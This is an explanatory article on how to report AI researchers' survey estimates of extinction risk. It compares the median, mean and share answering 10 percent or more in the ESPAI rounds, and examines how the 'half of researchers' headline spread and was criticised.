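# Reporting expert surveys on AI extinction risk: medians, means and tails

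## The surveys and the spread of their answers

Several research groups have asked people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many of the circulating figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run four times since 2016 among researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Their answers vary widely. Some put the probability at or near zero, about half put it at 5 percent or less, and a minority put it at 50 percent or more. How alarming these answers sound in a one-sentence report depends largely on how the writer summarises them.

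In October 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and 47 percent of the researchers answered 10 percent or more. A journalist could therefore write that AI researchers see a 5 percent risk, that they see a 16 percent risk, or that nearly half of them see a risk of at least 10 percent, and each figure would be correct. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still used the 2023 median and mean as benchmarks for an audience at Harvard University, whose average answer was 50.5 percent before the event began.

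### The respondents

AI Impacts ran the ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round. It appeared first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then in a journal version with fuller results from 2022 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

The first two rounds went only to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of the people who had published there the year before, because another survey was using the other half of the email addresses. Of those contacted, 738 answered. For 2023 they widened the pool to six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. They had working addresses for 18,459 authors and offered each $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. When the survey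 closed in late October, 2,778 had answered at least one question, 15 percent of those the invitation reached.

In June 2026, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a page on the survey's methods by its leader Katja Grace, still listed the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon". The 2023 answers are therefore the latest that AI Impacts has reported in full, and they were given when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

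To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers gave each respondent only some of the questions, chosen at random, and most questions went to between 5 and 50 percent of participants. Two kinds of question mentioned extinction. Everyone received the five-outcome question, which 2,704 people answered in 2023. The direct extinction questions came near the end in three versions, and each participant saw only one. About half of those who got that far received the most general wording, which drew 1,321 answers, and about a quarter received each of the other two, which drew 661 and 655.

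Under this design, only a random group of respondents saw each direct extinction question, which is why one question has 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 people. Some readers have wrongly taken this to mean that three quarters of respondents refused to answer it. AI Impacts points out that people who saw an ordinary question answered it 96 percent of the time on average, and that 95 percent of all respondents answered one of the direct extinction questions. Because the groups were drawn at random, each is a fair sample of the respondents, though not necessarily of AI researchers, and any difference between groups must come from the wording or from luck. The people who answered the five-outcome question are almost all the same people who answered a direct question, so agreement between the two kinds of question shows that respondents are fairly consistent, but it isn't confirmation from a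 second, independent survey.

### The questions

In the five-outcome question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100 percent among five outcomes to show how good or bad they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". The outcomes range from "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, through good on balance, more or less neutral, and bad on balance, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Discussions of extinction risk use the percentage that respondents give to this last outcome.

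The direct extinction questions drop the assumption and the five-way division. All three ask what probability the respondent puts on some cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what surrounds that phrase:

- The *general question* names "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no time limit.
- The *loss-of-control question* names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again without a time limit.
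- The *100-year question*, new in 2023, repeats the general question and adds "within the next 100 years".

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. The five-outcome question gives extinction as an example of a wider class of outcomes, and the direct questions combine it with disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some humans remain. As a result, the answers don't show how much probability belongs to literal extinction, and some respondents' written comments suggest that many had other disasters in mind.

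### Five statistics on ten invented answers

The statistics that summarise these answers are simple, and a short list is enough to define them. Suppose that ten researchers give the following probabilities, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The **median** is the middle answer when all answers are put in order, so half are at or below it and half are at or above it. A list of ten has no single middle answer, so the usual convention is to take the point halfway between the fifth and sixth. Both are 5 here, so the median is 5 percent. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against a common misreading of this number. A median of 5 percent means that the researcher in the middle gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance, not that 5 percent of researchers expect a catastrophe.

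The **mean** is the sum of all answers divided by their number. The ten answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3 percent. Seven of the ten researchers gave a lower figure. The answer of 80 accounts for 8 of the 16.3 percentage points, and the answers of 40 and 80 together account for 12.

A **threshold share** is the percentage of respondents whose answer reaches a chosen level. Four of the ten answers are 10 percent or higher, so the share at "10 percent or more" is 40 percent. If the threshold is "more than 10 percent", the researcher who answered exactly 10 is no longer counted, and the share falls to 30 percent.

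The **interquartile range** is the spread of the middle half of the answers, from the lower quartile (a quarter of the way up the ordered list) to the upper quartile (three quarters of the way up). Here the lower quartile is 1, the middle of the lower five answers, and the upper quartile is 20, the middle of the upper five, so the range is 19 points. Some software interpolates between neighbouring answers and would return 16.25 for this short list, but the two methods practically agree when there are hundreds of answers.

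The **standard deviation** measures spread around the mean. To compute it, take each answer's distance from the mean, square it, average the squares, and take the square root:

standard deviation = √( Σ(answer − mean)² ÷ number of answers )

The standard deviation of the ten answers is √(5,898.1 ÷ 10), or about 24.3 points. (Statisticians who treat the ten as a sample from a larger group divide by nine, which gives 25.6.) This is larger than the mean of 16.3. Since no answer can be below zero, none can be more than 16.3 points below the mean, so any answer 24 points away from the mean must be above it.

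### The results for 2022 and 2023

The table combines figures from the preprint and journal versions of Grace and colleagues' paper. All entries after the number of answers are percentages or percentage points. A dash marks a figure missing from both versions.

| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
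| Five-outcome question, worst outcome | 2022 | 559 | 14 | – | 5 | – | 48 |
| Five-outcome question, worst outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 9 | – | 5 | – | 38 |
| General question | 2022 | 149 | 15.7 | 22.1 | 5 | 19 | – |
| General question | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2 | 23 | 5 | 19 | 47 |
| Loss-of-control question | 2022 | 162 | 20.5 | 26.2 | 10 | 29 | – |
| Loss-of-control question | 2023 | 661 | 19.4 | 26 | 10 | 29 | 51 |
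| 100-year question | 2023 | 655 | 14.4 | 22.2 | 5 | 19.9 | 41 |

The ten invented answers are close to the 2023 answers to the general question. The median and interquartile range are the same, the mean is a tenth of a percentage point higher, and the standard deviation is a point or two larger. Only the share of answers at 10 percent or more clearly differs, at 40 percent for the invented answers and 47 percent for the 2023 answers.

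The shares in the last column count respondents who gave a chance of 10 percent or more, although the published wording is inconsistent. The wording is "at least" a 10 percent chance in the abstracts of both versions and "10% or higher" in the chart of the same figures, but in the running text Grace and colleagues describe the shares of 47, 51 and 41 percent as respondents who estimated a chance "greater than 10%". That can't be right, because on the loss-of-control question the exact share is 51.4 percent and the median answer is exactly 10 percent. If 51.4 percent of the answers had been above 10, the median would have been above 10 too. The share of respondents strictly above 10 percent is smaller, perhaps much smaller, since people tend to give round numbers like 10.

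### The shape of the answers

Very low answers are common. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 42 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability below 5 percent. At most 36 percent gave it exactly zero, since Grace and colleagues found that 64 percent gave more than zero to both the best and the worst outcome.

The interquartile ranges for the direct questions show roughly where the quartiles lie. On the general question, the range is 19 points and the median is 5 percent, so the lower quartile is between 0 and 5 percent and the upper quartile is between 19 and 24 percent. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the quartiles are most likely 1 and 20, which would put a quarter of the respondents at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 20 percent or more. The 100-year question has a range of 19.9 points, which quartiles of 0.1 and 20 would produce exactly. If those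 are the quartiles, a quarter of that group put the risk over the coming century at 0.1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more.

Answers of 0 or 1 percent may not be literal. A respondent who types 0 may believe that the event is impossible, or may think its chance is too small for an ordinary percentage. Grace writes in the AI Impacts page on methods that she would not be surprised if many of the entries of 0 and 1 percent stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She adds that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. She is correct, since changing every 1 to 0.001 would lower the mean by less than one point. The change would matter a great deal to a summary based on logarithms, because 1 percent and 0.001 percent are far apart on a logarithmic scale.

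Higher answers bunch at round numbers. On the general question the median is exactly 5 percent, so no more than half of the respondents answered above 5. Yet 47 percent answered 10 or more, which leaves at most about 3 percent who chose a number between 5 and 10. On the five-outcome question, where the median is also 5 percent, 57.8 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5 percent. No more than half gave it above 5, so at least 7.8 percent chose exactly 5. Respondents seem to pick from a few familiar figures, so a summary figure of 5 or 10 is not evidence that they weighed it against 4 or 7.

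On the general question, the upper tail, meaning the minority of answers far above the median, is heavy. The 53 percent of respondents who answered below 10 contributed at most 2.8 points to the mean of 16.2, because nearly all of them answered 5 or lower. The other 47 percent contributed the rest, more than four fifths of the total, so their own average must have been between 28 and 35 percent. The group behind the headline "nearly half say at least 10 percent" therefore did not mostly answer 10. It also includes people who answered 20, 50 and presumably 90.

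In 2023, the five-outcome question had a thinner tail of high answers than the general question. One respondent in ten gave the worst outcome a probability of 25 percent or more, whereas at least one in four answered 19 percent or more on the general question. The tail on the five-outcome question had been thicker in 2022. AI Impacts reported that 9 percent of that year's respondents gave the worst outcome at least 50 percent, up from 3 percent in 2016.

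Some optimists also give high answers. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48 percent of this group gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5 percent. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave the best outcome at least 5 percent. Many respondents consider a wide range of outcomes possible, and one who answers 10 percent on extinction may well expect a very good outcome from AI.

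Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to the worst outcome on the five-outcome question fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents giving it 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median stayed at 5 percent, as in 2016. Answers to the direct questions hardly changed. Chance could partly explain this difference, since only 149 people answered the general question in 2022. The standard error of a mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, measures how much the mean is likely to vary by chance. For the general question it was 22.1 ÷ √149, or about 1.8 points, in 2022 and about 0.6 in 2023. The mean on that question rose by half a point, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way at the 95 percent level. A fall of 5 points, as on the five-outcome question, lies outside that margin. A report on the trend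 over these fourteen months therefore depends on which question the writer picks.

These bounds come from published summaries, and anyone can check them against the survey responses. AI Impacts' page for the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to all the anonymised responses, and Tom Adamczewski has written open-source code for analysing them. The code accompanies the report that *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces.

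The same AI Impacts page also gives the mean and median for each of the five outcomes in 2023, from best to worst. The means are 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9 percent, which add up to 100 because each respondent's answers do. The medians are 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent, which add up to 75. Each median describes the middle respondent on one outcome, who may be a different person for each outcome. The five medians together are not a forecast anyone could hold, because the probabilities in a forecast must add up to 100.

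## The case for reporting the median

AI Impacts leads with the median when it reports what researchers think about extinction, which fits the question the survey set out to answer. Grace (2017) wrote in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that quotations from famous researchers can show that worry about AI is no longer a fringe view, but don't give a clear idea of how opinion is distributed. The worried researchers might be a loud minority or typical of the field.

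The mean does not show whether many researchers are concerned or a few are certain of catastrophe. If 16 percent of researchers were certain of catastrophe and everyone else answered zero, the mean would be 16 percent, almost exactly the mean for the general question in 2023, and the median would be zero. A median of 5 percent is possible only if at least half of the respondents answered 5 percent or more. The median therefore supports Grace and colleagues' conclusion that many AI researchers share the concern, which the mean could not do.

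The median, 5, is also an answer that many respondents gave, whereas probably nobody typed the mean, 16.2. The medians for different outcomes may come from different people, though, so together they may not describe any one respondent's views.

### Why extreme answers leave the median alone

The median depends only on the middle of the sorted answers. In the list of ten invented answers (0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80), the fifth and sixth are both 5, so the median is 5. Changing the 80 to 10 lowers the mean from 16.3 to 9.3, and changing it to 100 raises the mean to 18.3, but the median stays at 5 in both cases. An answer above the middle can change without affecting the median as long as it stays above the middle, and the same is true of answers below it.

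The median gives useful protection against careless survey answers. Respondents answer each ESPAI timing question with three linked numbers, which makes some mistakes visible. In 2023, about 200 of some 2,750 respondents gave at least one set of answers in which the probability that AI had reached a milestone fell over time. Grace and colleagues removed those answers. On a question about the causes of AI progress, they saw many more answers of 0 and 100 percent than they expected and suspected that people had misunderstood the question. A direct extinction question requires only one number, so only an impossible number reveals a mistake, and the organisers found two. The data still include anyone who misread the question or typed 50 because they had no idea. In a median, each of them counts only as one high answer, however high the number.

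An outlier can move the mean further when a survey allows more extreme answers. In a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, experts gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, and could choose any year up to 5000. The median was 2040 and the mean 2081. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) attributes the gap to the lack of room for outliers on the early side. In a group of a hundred people, one answer of 5000 adds about 30 years to the mean. The ESPAI organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years, and one such answer in a thousand would add 100,000 years to the mean.

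The argument from outliers is weaker for extinction risk because probabilities can't exceed 100 percent. Any one of the 1,321 people who answered the general question could shift the mean by less than a tenth of a point. Careless answers would have to be common to distort it much. If 5 percent of respondents typed 50 when their considered answer was close to zero, they would add 2.5 points to the mean, which is noticeable but doesn't explain most of the 16.2 percent.

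A median can also stay the same when some answers are missing. AI Impacts considers a worst case for the 2023 survey, in which the least worried 5 percent of respondents quit before the end and the least worried 5 percent of the rest skipped the direct extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now 45 percent of the way up the ordered list, which is 5 percent, the same as the reported median.

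On the five-outcome question in 2023, 42.2 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability below 5 percent. Adding about 16 people for every 100 respondents, all with answers below 5 percent, would pull the median below 5 percent, since (42.2 + 16) ÷ 116 is just over one half. Drop-outs could not plausibly cause that shift, but the researchers who never replied could, because they outnumbered respondents by more than five to one. If 52 percent of them would have answered below 5 percent, compared with 42 percent of respondents, the median for everyone invited would be below 5 percent. A few extreme answers would therefore have little effect on the median, but a moderate difference of opinion between those who replied and those who didn't would be enough to change it.

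### What changed between 2016 and 2023

The best-known evidence that the median is stable comes from repeating the survey. On the five-outcome question, the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Other summaries of the same answers changed a good deal. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Period | Summary of the worst outcome | Earlier survey | Later survey |
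|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | Median | 5 | 5 |
| 2016 to 2022 | Share at 50% or more | 3 | 9 |
| 2022 to 2023 | Median | 5 | 5 |
| 2022 to 2023 | Mean | 14 | 9 |
| 2022 to 2023 | Share at 10% or more | 48 | 38 |

The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance tripled between 2016 and 2022, from about 11 of 355 people to about 50 of 559. AI Impacts called this the most notable change between the two surveys. Chance is unlikely to explain the 6-point difference, which is about four times its standard error, and the survey itself didn't change much. This group contributed at least 1.5 points to the mean in 2016 and at least 4.5 in 2022. The increase didn't affect the median of 5 percent, because when some people move from 10 percent to 50, the number of people on each side of 5 stays the same.

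From 2022 to 2023, the mean and the share of respondents answering 10 percent or more both fell, while the median again stayed the same. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge could make the years harder to compare. They answer that the 58 percent of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, appeared to have very similar opinions to the full sample. However, the detailed comparison in their appendix covers only forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. The two groups mostly agree on those dates, but this doesn't establish whether they agree about catastrophe.

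Two further differences between the surveys make it hard to read the fall as a change of mind. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, according to its page on that survey. The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73 percent in 2022 to 95 percent in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 were less worried than those who stayed, the 2022 figures for the upper tail were too high, and part of the fall is an artefact. Answers to the direct extinction questions hardly changed between the two years, which is another reason for caution. A writer who reports only the median avoids overstating this doubtful fall, but would also have missed the much better supported rise between 2016 and 2022.

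In addition, not every survey of this population has found the steady 5 percent median of the AI Impacts series. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a 2019 survey that put a near-identical five-outcome question to NeurIPS and ICML authors, along with some of the 2016 respondents. The median for the worst outcome was 2 percent. Part of the difference may be due to the definition of the technology that most respondents read, which was less demanding and required machines to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Yet although the median was less than half that of 2016, the general outlook barely changed. Zhang and colleagues averaged all five outcomes into a score, with 0 for neutral and 1 for "on balance good", and it was 0.59, compared with 0.52 in 2016, a change that was not statistically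 significant.

### How round numbers make the median jump

A median can stay the same for years and then double, because respondents favour round numbers. When many people answer 5%, many answer 10% and almost nobody gives a number in between, the median stays at 5% until fewer than half of respondents answer 5% or less. It then moves almost directly to 10%.

The ten invented answers show this on a small scale. If one of the two researchers who answered 5 changes to 10, the median becomes 7.5, halfway between the two middle answers. If the other does the same, the median becomes 10, while the mean has risen only from 16.3 to 17.3. Two small changes near the middle therefore double the median, although changing the 80 to 10 did not move it at all.

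In real surveys, the median has come close to jumping from 5 to 10 percent. On the five-outcome question in 2022, 48 percent of the 559 respondents answered 10 percent or more. If about a dozen people who answered 5 percent had answered 10, the median would have been 10 percent, and AI Impacts would have reported that it had doubled since 2016. On the general question in 2023, about forty of the 1,321 respondents would have had to change their answers in the same way to move the median to 10 percent.

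On the loss-of-control question, 51.4 percent of the 661 respondents in 2023 answered 10 percent or more, and the median was 10. If ten of those who answered 10 or more had answered 5 instead, the median would have dropped below 10. On the general question, 47 percent answered 10 or more and the median was 5, so a small difference in shares produced a twofold difference in medians. The margin of error on the gap between the shares is nearly 5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The means, 16.2 percent on the general question and 19.4 percent on the loss-of-control question, give a better idea of how far apart the two groups were.

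Comparisons between kinds of researcher have the same weakness. On the five-outcome question, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5 percent among both academics and industry researchers, in every region they compared, and both among people who had thought a lot about the subject and among those who had thought less about it. Seniority was an exception. Among respondents with at least ten years in their current field, 51.4 percent gave the worst outcome a probability of 5 percent or more, so the group's median was at least 5 percent. Among those with at least twenty years, the share was 48 percent, so the median was below 5 percent. A reader who saw only the medians might see a generational divide, though the shares differ by less than four percentage points.

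The median sometimes falls between round numbers. On the direct questions, it was 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. Fixed answer bands make the median less precise. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose from bands, so its median is known only to lie in the 40 to 60 percent band.

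### What a median of 5 percent describes

"The median expert says 5 percent" means that 5 percent is the middle answer when responses are ranked. "Experts say the risk is 5 percent" wrongly implies that they share an estimate. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 57.8 percent of respondents answered at least 5 percent and 38 percent answered at least 10 percent, so at most about a fifth answered exactly 5 percent.

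It is easy to turn a statement about the median researcher into one about researchers as a group. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports in a single list of findings that the median researcher sees a one in twenty chance of an extremely bad outcome and, a few lines later, that a group of scientists guesses the chance is 5 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the same shift in news headlines about the 2023 results.

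There are good reasons for treating the median as the neutral choice. Each respondent counts once, as higher or lower, and nobody gains influence by giving an extreme number. The result is also the same whether the analyst works with probabilities, odds or logarithms, because converting between them doesn't change the order of the answers. Finally, no other single number has a smaller average distance from the answers. Moving the summary up by one point brings it closer to everyone above and further from everyone below, so the average distance is smallest where the two groups are equal in size. In the invented list, the average distance is 14.7 points from the median and 18.2 from the mean.

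But when the answers are lopsided, ignoring how far they lie from the median in both tails leaves out much more on one side than the other. The four invented answers below 5 are a total of 17 points below it, while the four above 5 are a total of 130 points above it. In a large group, a median of 5 percent is compatible with any mean from 2.5 percent (if the lower half all say 0 and the upper half all say 5) to 52.5 percent (if the lower half all say 5 and the upper half all say 100). Most people would regard these as very different states of expert opinion.

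The median is well suited to describing where the middle of the profession stands. It shows whether the typical AI researcher dismisses the risk, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how extreme the answers of the most and least worried researchers are. For estimating the risk itself, those answers may matter. The difference between 20 and 90 percent may carry information, as may the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million, and anyone who considers how bad a catastrophe would be will want a figure that responds to both.

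AI Impacts itself uses a mean to estimate when machines will outperform people at every task. Its researchers fit a curve to each respondent's answers, showing the probability that this will have happened by each year, and then average the curves. The survey's best-known forecast, a 50 percent chance of such machines by 2047, comes from this average. Taking the mean for the general extinction question gives 16.2 percent, while the median is 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues preferred a method based on medians for the same kind of timeline data, because it is less sensitive to outliers and earlier studies had found it more accurate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, says that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement.

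## The case for reporting how many researchers say 10 percent or more

A much-quoted claim about these surveys is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. "Half" here is a threshold share, not a median or a mean. Unlike a median, a threshold share can show directly how many people are seriously worried, without committing the writer to a single figure for the risk. The claim is based on the 2022 ESPAI, and its wording changed as it spread.

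### From the 2022 survey to the headline

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports among its main findings that 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. It adds that 25 percent put the chance at zero. Both figures come from the five-outcome question, which 559 people answered, so about 268 people answered 10 percent or more and about 140 answered zero. For the direct extinction questions, the page gives only medians, which were 5 percent on the general question and 10 percent on the loss-of-control question.

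The claim that half of researchers see such a risk began to circulate at the end of 2022, according to Mathias Sundin's Warp News article *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. It reached the New York Times on 24 March 2023 in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Center for Humane Technology founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. The three ask readers whether they would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

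On 13 April, Harris shared a video of "The AI Dilemma", a talk he gives with Raskin. In the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, counted three mentions of the survey in the talk. On 25 April, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) made the claim twice in a Time article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, with an asteroid in place of the airplane.

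The table sets out how each version describes the people and the outcome. The last column gives the survey question closest to its wording.

| Version | Who gave 10 percent or more | To what | Closest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, August 2022 | "48% of respondents" | "an extremely bad outcome" | Five-outcome |
| Harari and colleagues, March 2023 | "Half of those surveyed" | "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment) from future A.I. systems" | General |
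| "The AI Dilemma", quoted by Techdirt | "Half of" "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction from "future AI systems" or from "human inability to control future AI systems" | General and loss-of-control |
| Harris's website, quoted by Sundin | "Half of AI researchers" | "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI" | Loss-of-control |
| Tegmark, April 2023 | "half of AI researchers", later "half of all AI researchers" | AI "causing human extinction" | General |
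| Harris on Twitter, quoted by Techdirt | "50%" | "EVERYONE DIES" | None |

"Half" is accurate for the loss-of-control question. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in a post whose title asks whether half of the field really believes in "a 10% chance AI will kill us all". By her count, which Weiss-Blatt repeats, 81 people had answered 10 percent or more. As 162 people answered the question, that is exactly 50 percent. (The count doesn't quite fit the published median. If 81 people answered below 10 percent and anyone answered exactly 10, the point halfway between the two middle answers would be below 10. Either the count is an answer or so short or AI Impacts rounded the median, but the share is about half in any case.)

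"Half" is too high for the general question. That question received 149 answers, so the median of 5 percent is the 75th answer when they are ranked, and at most 74 people could have answered more than 5 percent. The share who answered 10 percent or more was therefore below 50 percent, possibly well below. The New York Times essay takes the phrase about future AI systems from the loss-of-control question but omits the inability to control them, so its wording describes the general question.

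Tegmark's wording is also closest to the general question, but he links to the AI Impacts page, where the only reported share of researchers who said 10 percent or more is the 48 percent for the five-outcome question. Rounding 48 percent to "half" can mislead, because a reader who takes "half" literally will infer a median of about 10 percent, twice the 5 percent AI Impacts reported.

The essay also overstates how many people answered 10 percent or more. Half of "over 700" is more than 350, but only 81 people gave such an answer on the loss-of-control question, at most 74 on the general question and about 268 on the five-outcome question. The essay also calls the 700 the researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts had invited authors from two academic conferences, wherever they worked.

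### The objections

Sundin's main objection is that the figure rests on a response rate of 4 percent, and he considers it unreasonable to draw far-reaching conclusions from so few people. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people, and 162 of them (3.8 percent) answered the loss-of-control question.

The 4 percent figure counts two groups as non-respondents: people who declined the survey, and people who took it but never saw this question because AI Impacts assigned the direct questions at random. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents, but the same calculation gives only 3.6 percent (661 answers from 18,459 working addresses). The organisers could have raised the figure by asking everyone the same question, but that wouldn't have made the respondents any more typical of the field. The relevant response rate is the one for the whole survey, which was 17 percent in 2022, low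 enough to cause concern if the people who declined hold different views.

A better objection to the 2022 count is that only 73 percent of that year's respondents finished the survey. If unworried people were more likely to quit, the 162 would include too large a share of worried people.

Weiss-Blatt calls it a stretch to turn 81 people, some of them students, into half of a profession that numbers in the hundreds of thousands. The size of the profession matters less than this suggests. The margin of error for a share depends almost entirely on the size of the sample:

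margin at the 95 percent level = 1.96 × √( share × (1 − share) ÷ number of answers )

For a share of 50 percent and 162 answers, the margin of error is 7.7 percentage points either way, or a range of 42 to 58 percent. The margin would be almost the same whether the profession had ten thousand people or a million. But the formula assumes a random sample of the profession, and the 162 were a random sample only of the conference authors who chose to reply. Weiss-Blatt is right to reject "half of all AI researchers" because of this self-selection, not because 81 is a small number.

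She also complains that the question sets no time limit, that "disempowerment" is vague and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. Later work has dealt with the first and third complaints, but "disempowerment" is as vague as before. The 2023 survey added the 100-year question, to which 41 percent of respondents still answered 10 percent or more. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2022 and 2023 results together in October 2025.

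Weiss-Blatt also distrusts the organisers because of their ties to groups that work on existential risk from AI. AI Impacts replies that it has found funding easily, so it has little reason to please its funders, and that much of the money pays respondents to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer about money, but it doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's other worry, that the organisers were already alarmed about AI when they wrote the questions.

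Sundin also accuses Harris and Tegmark of selecting the most frightening result. He argues that they used the direct question with a median of 10 percent rather than the other direct question, which had a median of 5 percent. The accusation applies better to Harris's website than to Tegmark's article, which may be based on the five-outcome question.

All of them left out the good outcomes. Sundin points out that 110 of the 559 people who answered the five-outcome question (20 percent) gave an extremely good outcome a chance of 50 percent or more, while only 50 (9 percent) gave an extremely bad one that much. These are threshold shares too, and the comparison also works at the headline's threshold of 10 percent. The median for an extremely good outcome in 2022 was 10 percent, so at least half of the respondents gave it a chance of 10 percent or more. The sentence "Half of AI researchers see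 at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely good future" would have had firmer support than the one that became famous.

Sundin finds the airplane comparison misleading because the engineers in it have built an airplane, whereas in 2023 nobody knew how to build the superintelligent AI that might wipe out humanity. He likens the survey to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the safety of a jumbo jet. This is a good reason to distrust the respondents' numbers, but it applies equally to those who answered zero, and learning that the engineers were guessing would not reassure passengers much. The comparison also doesn't justify a headline that counts researchers who answered 10 percent or more and ignores those who answered 5, since most people would refuse to board at a risk of 1 percent.

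Weiss-Blatt's last objection is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as deepfakes, bias and weak cybersecurity. Tegmark had already replied to this kind of criticism in his article. He writes that he supports more work on such harms, but that refusing to discuss superintelligence because of them is like refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because of climate change.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern eleven possible developments deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. For each of the other developments, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, more than 30 percent said the same.

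### The 2023 repeat

When AI Impacts asked the loss-of-control question again in 2023, 340 of the 661 respondents (51.4 percent) gave 10 percent or more. The margin of error shrank to 3.8 points, for a range of about 48 to 55 percent. Almost everyone finished the survey this time, and the share was still about the same as in 2022, so it is less likely that people leaving early had inflated Mitchell's count of 81.

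So the 2022 result was not due to chance in a small sample. But in the 2023 survey, the shares for the other wordings were all below half: 47 percent on the general question, 41 percent on the 100-year question and 38 percent on the five-outcome question. The share on the general question stays just below 50 percent even at the top of its margin of error. The loss-of-control question had the highest share although it covers only one route to disaster, perhaps because a specific cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

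Across the three direct questions, about 1,230 of 2,637 people (47 percent) answered 10 percent or more. "Nearly half" is a fair summary, but Grace and colleagues' phrasing in their abstract, "between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question", is better because it shows that the wording matters.

### What the share can establish

The best argument for reporting the threshold share is that it measures how many researchers are worried and leaves open how large the risk is. AI Impacts notes that commentators have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that were true, the public would have good reason to feel reassured. A count of worried researchers can show that the assumption is false, even if they are all wrong about the probability.

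This conclusion holds even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10 percent. The 1,230 people who answered 10 percent or more would still be one in fifteen of the 18,459 researchers whom the 2023 invitation reached. That is a small minority, but far more than a handful of well-known pessimists. The claim that half of the field is worried, however, would be false if the people who didn't reply were much less worried than those who did.

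Other evidence suggests that the real share is well above one in fifteen. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues. In it, 36 percent of 327 respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent might call that plausible, so the 36 percent isn't an estimate of how many would say 10 percent or more. Still, the survey is separate evidence, because a different team ran it with a different group of researchers.

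In the 2023 ESPAI, 54 percent of respondents said the danger of an advanced AI system pursuing a badly specified goal was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. This measure of concern doesn't depend on how well respondents estimate probabilities.

But shares can just as easily support the opposite impression. Of the 671 people asked in the same survey how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A headline that most AI researchers blame such fears on misunderstanding would be as accurate as one about extinction. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher can think the public's fears are confused and still see a serious risk, but a reader who saw only one would get a lopsided picture of the field.

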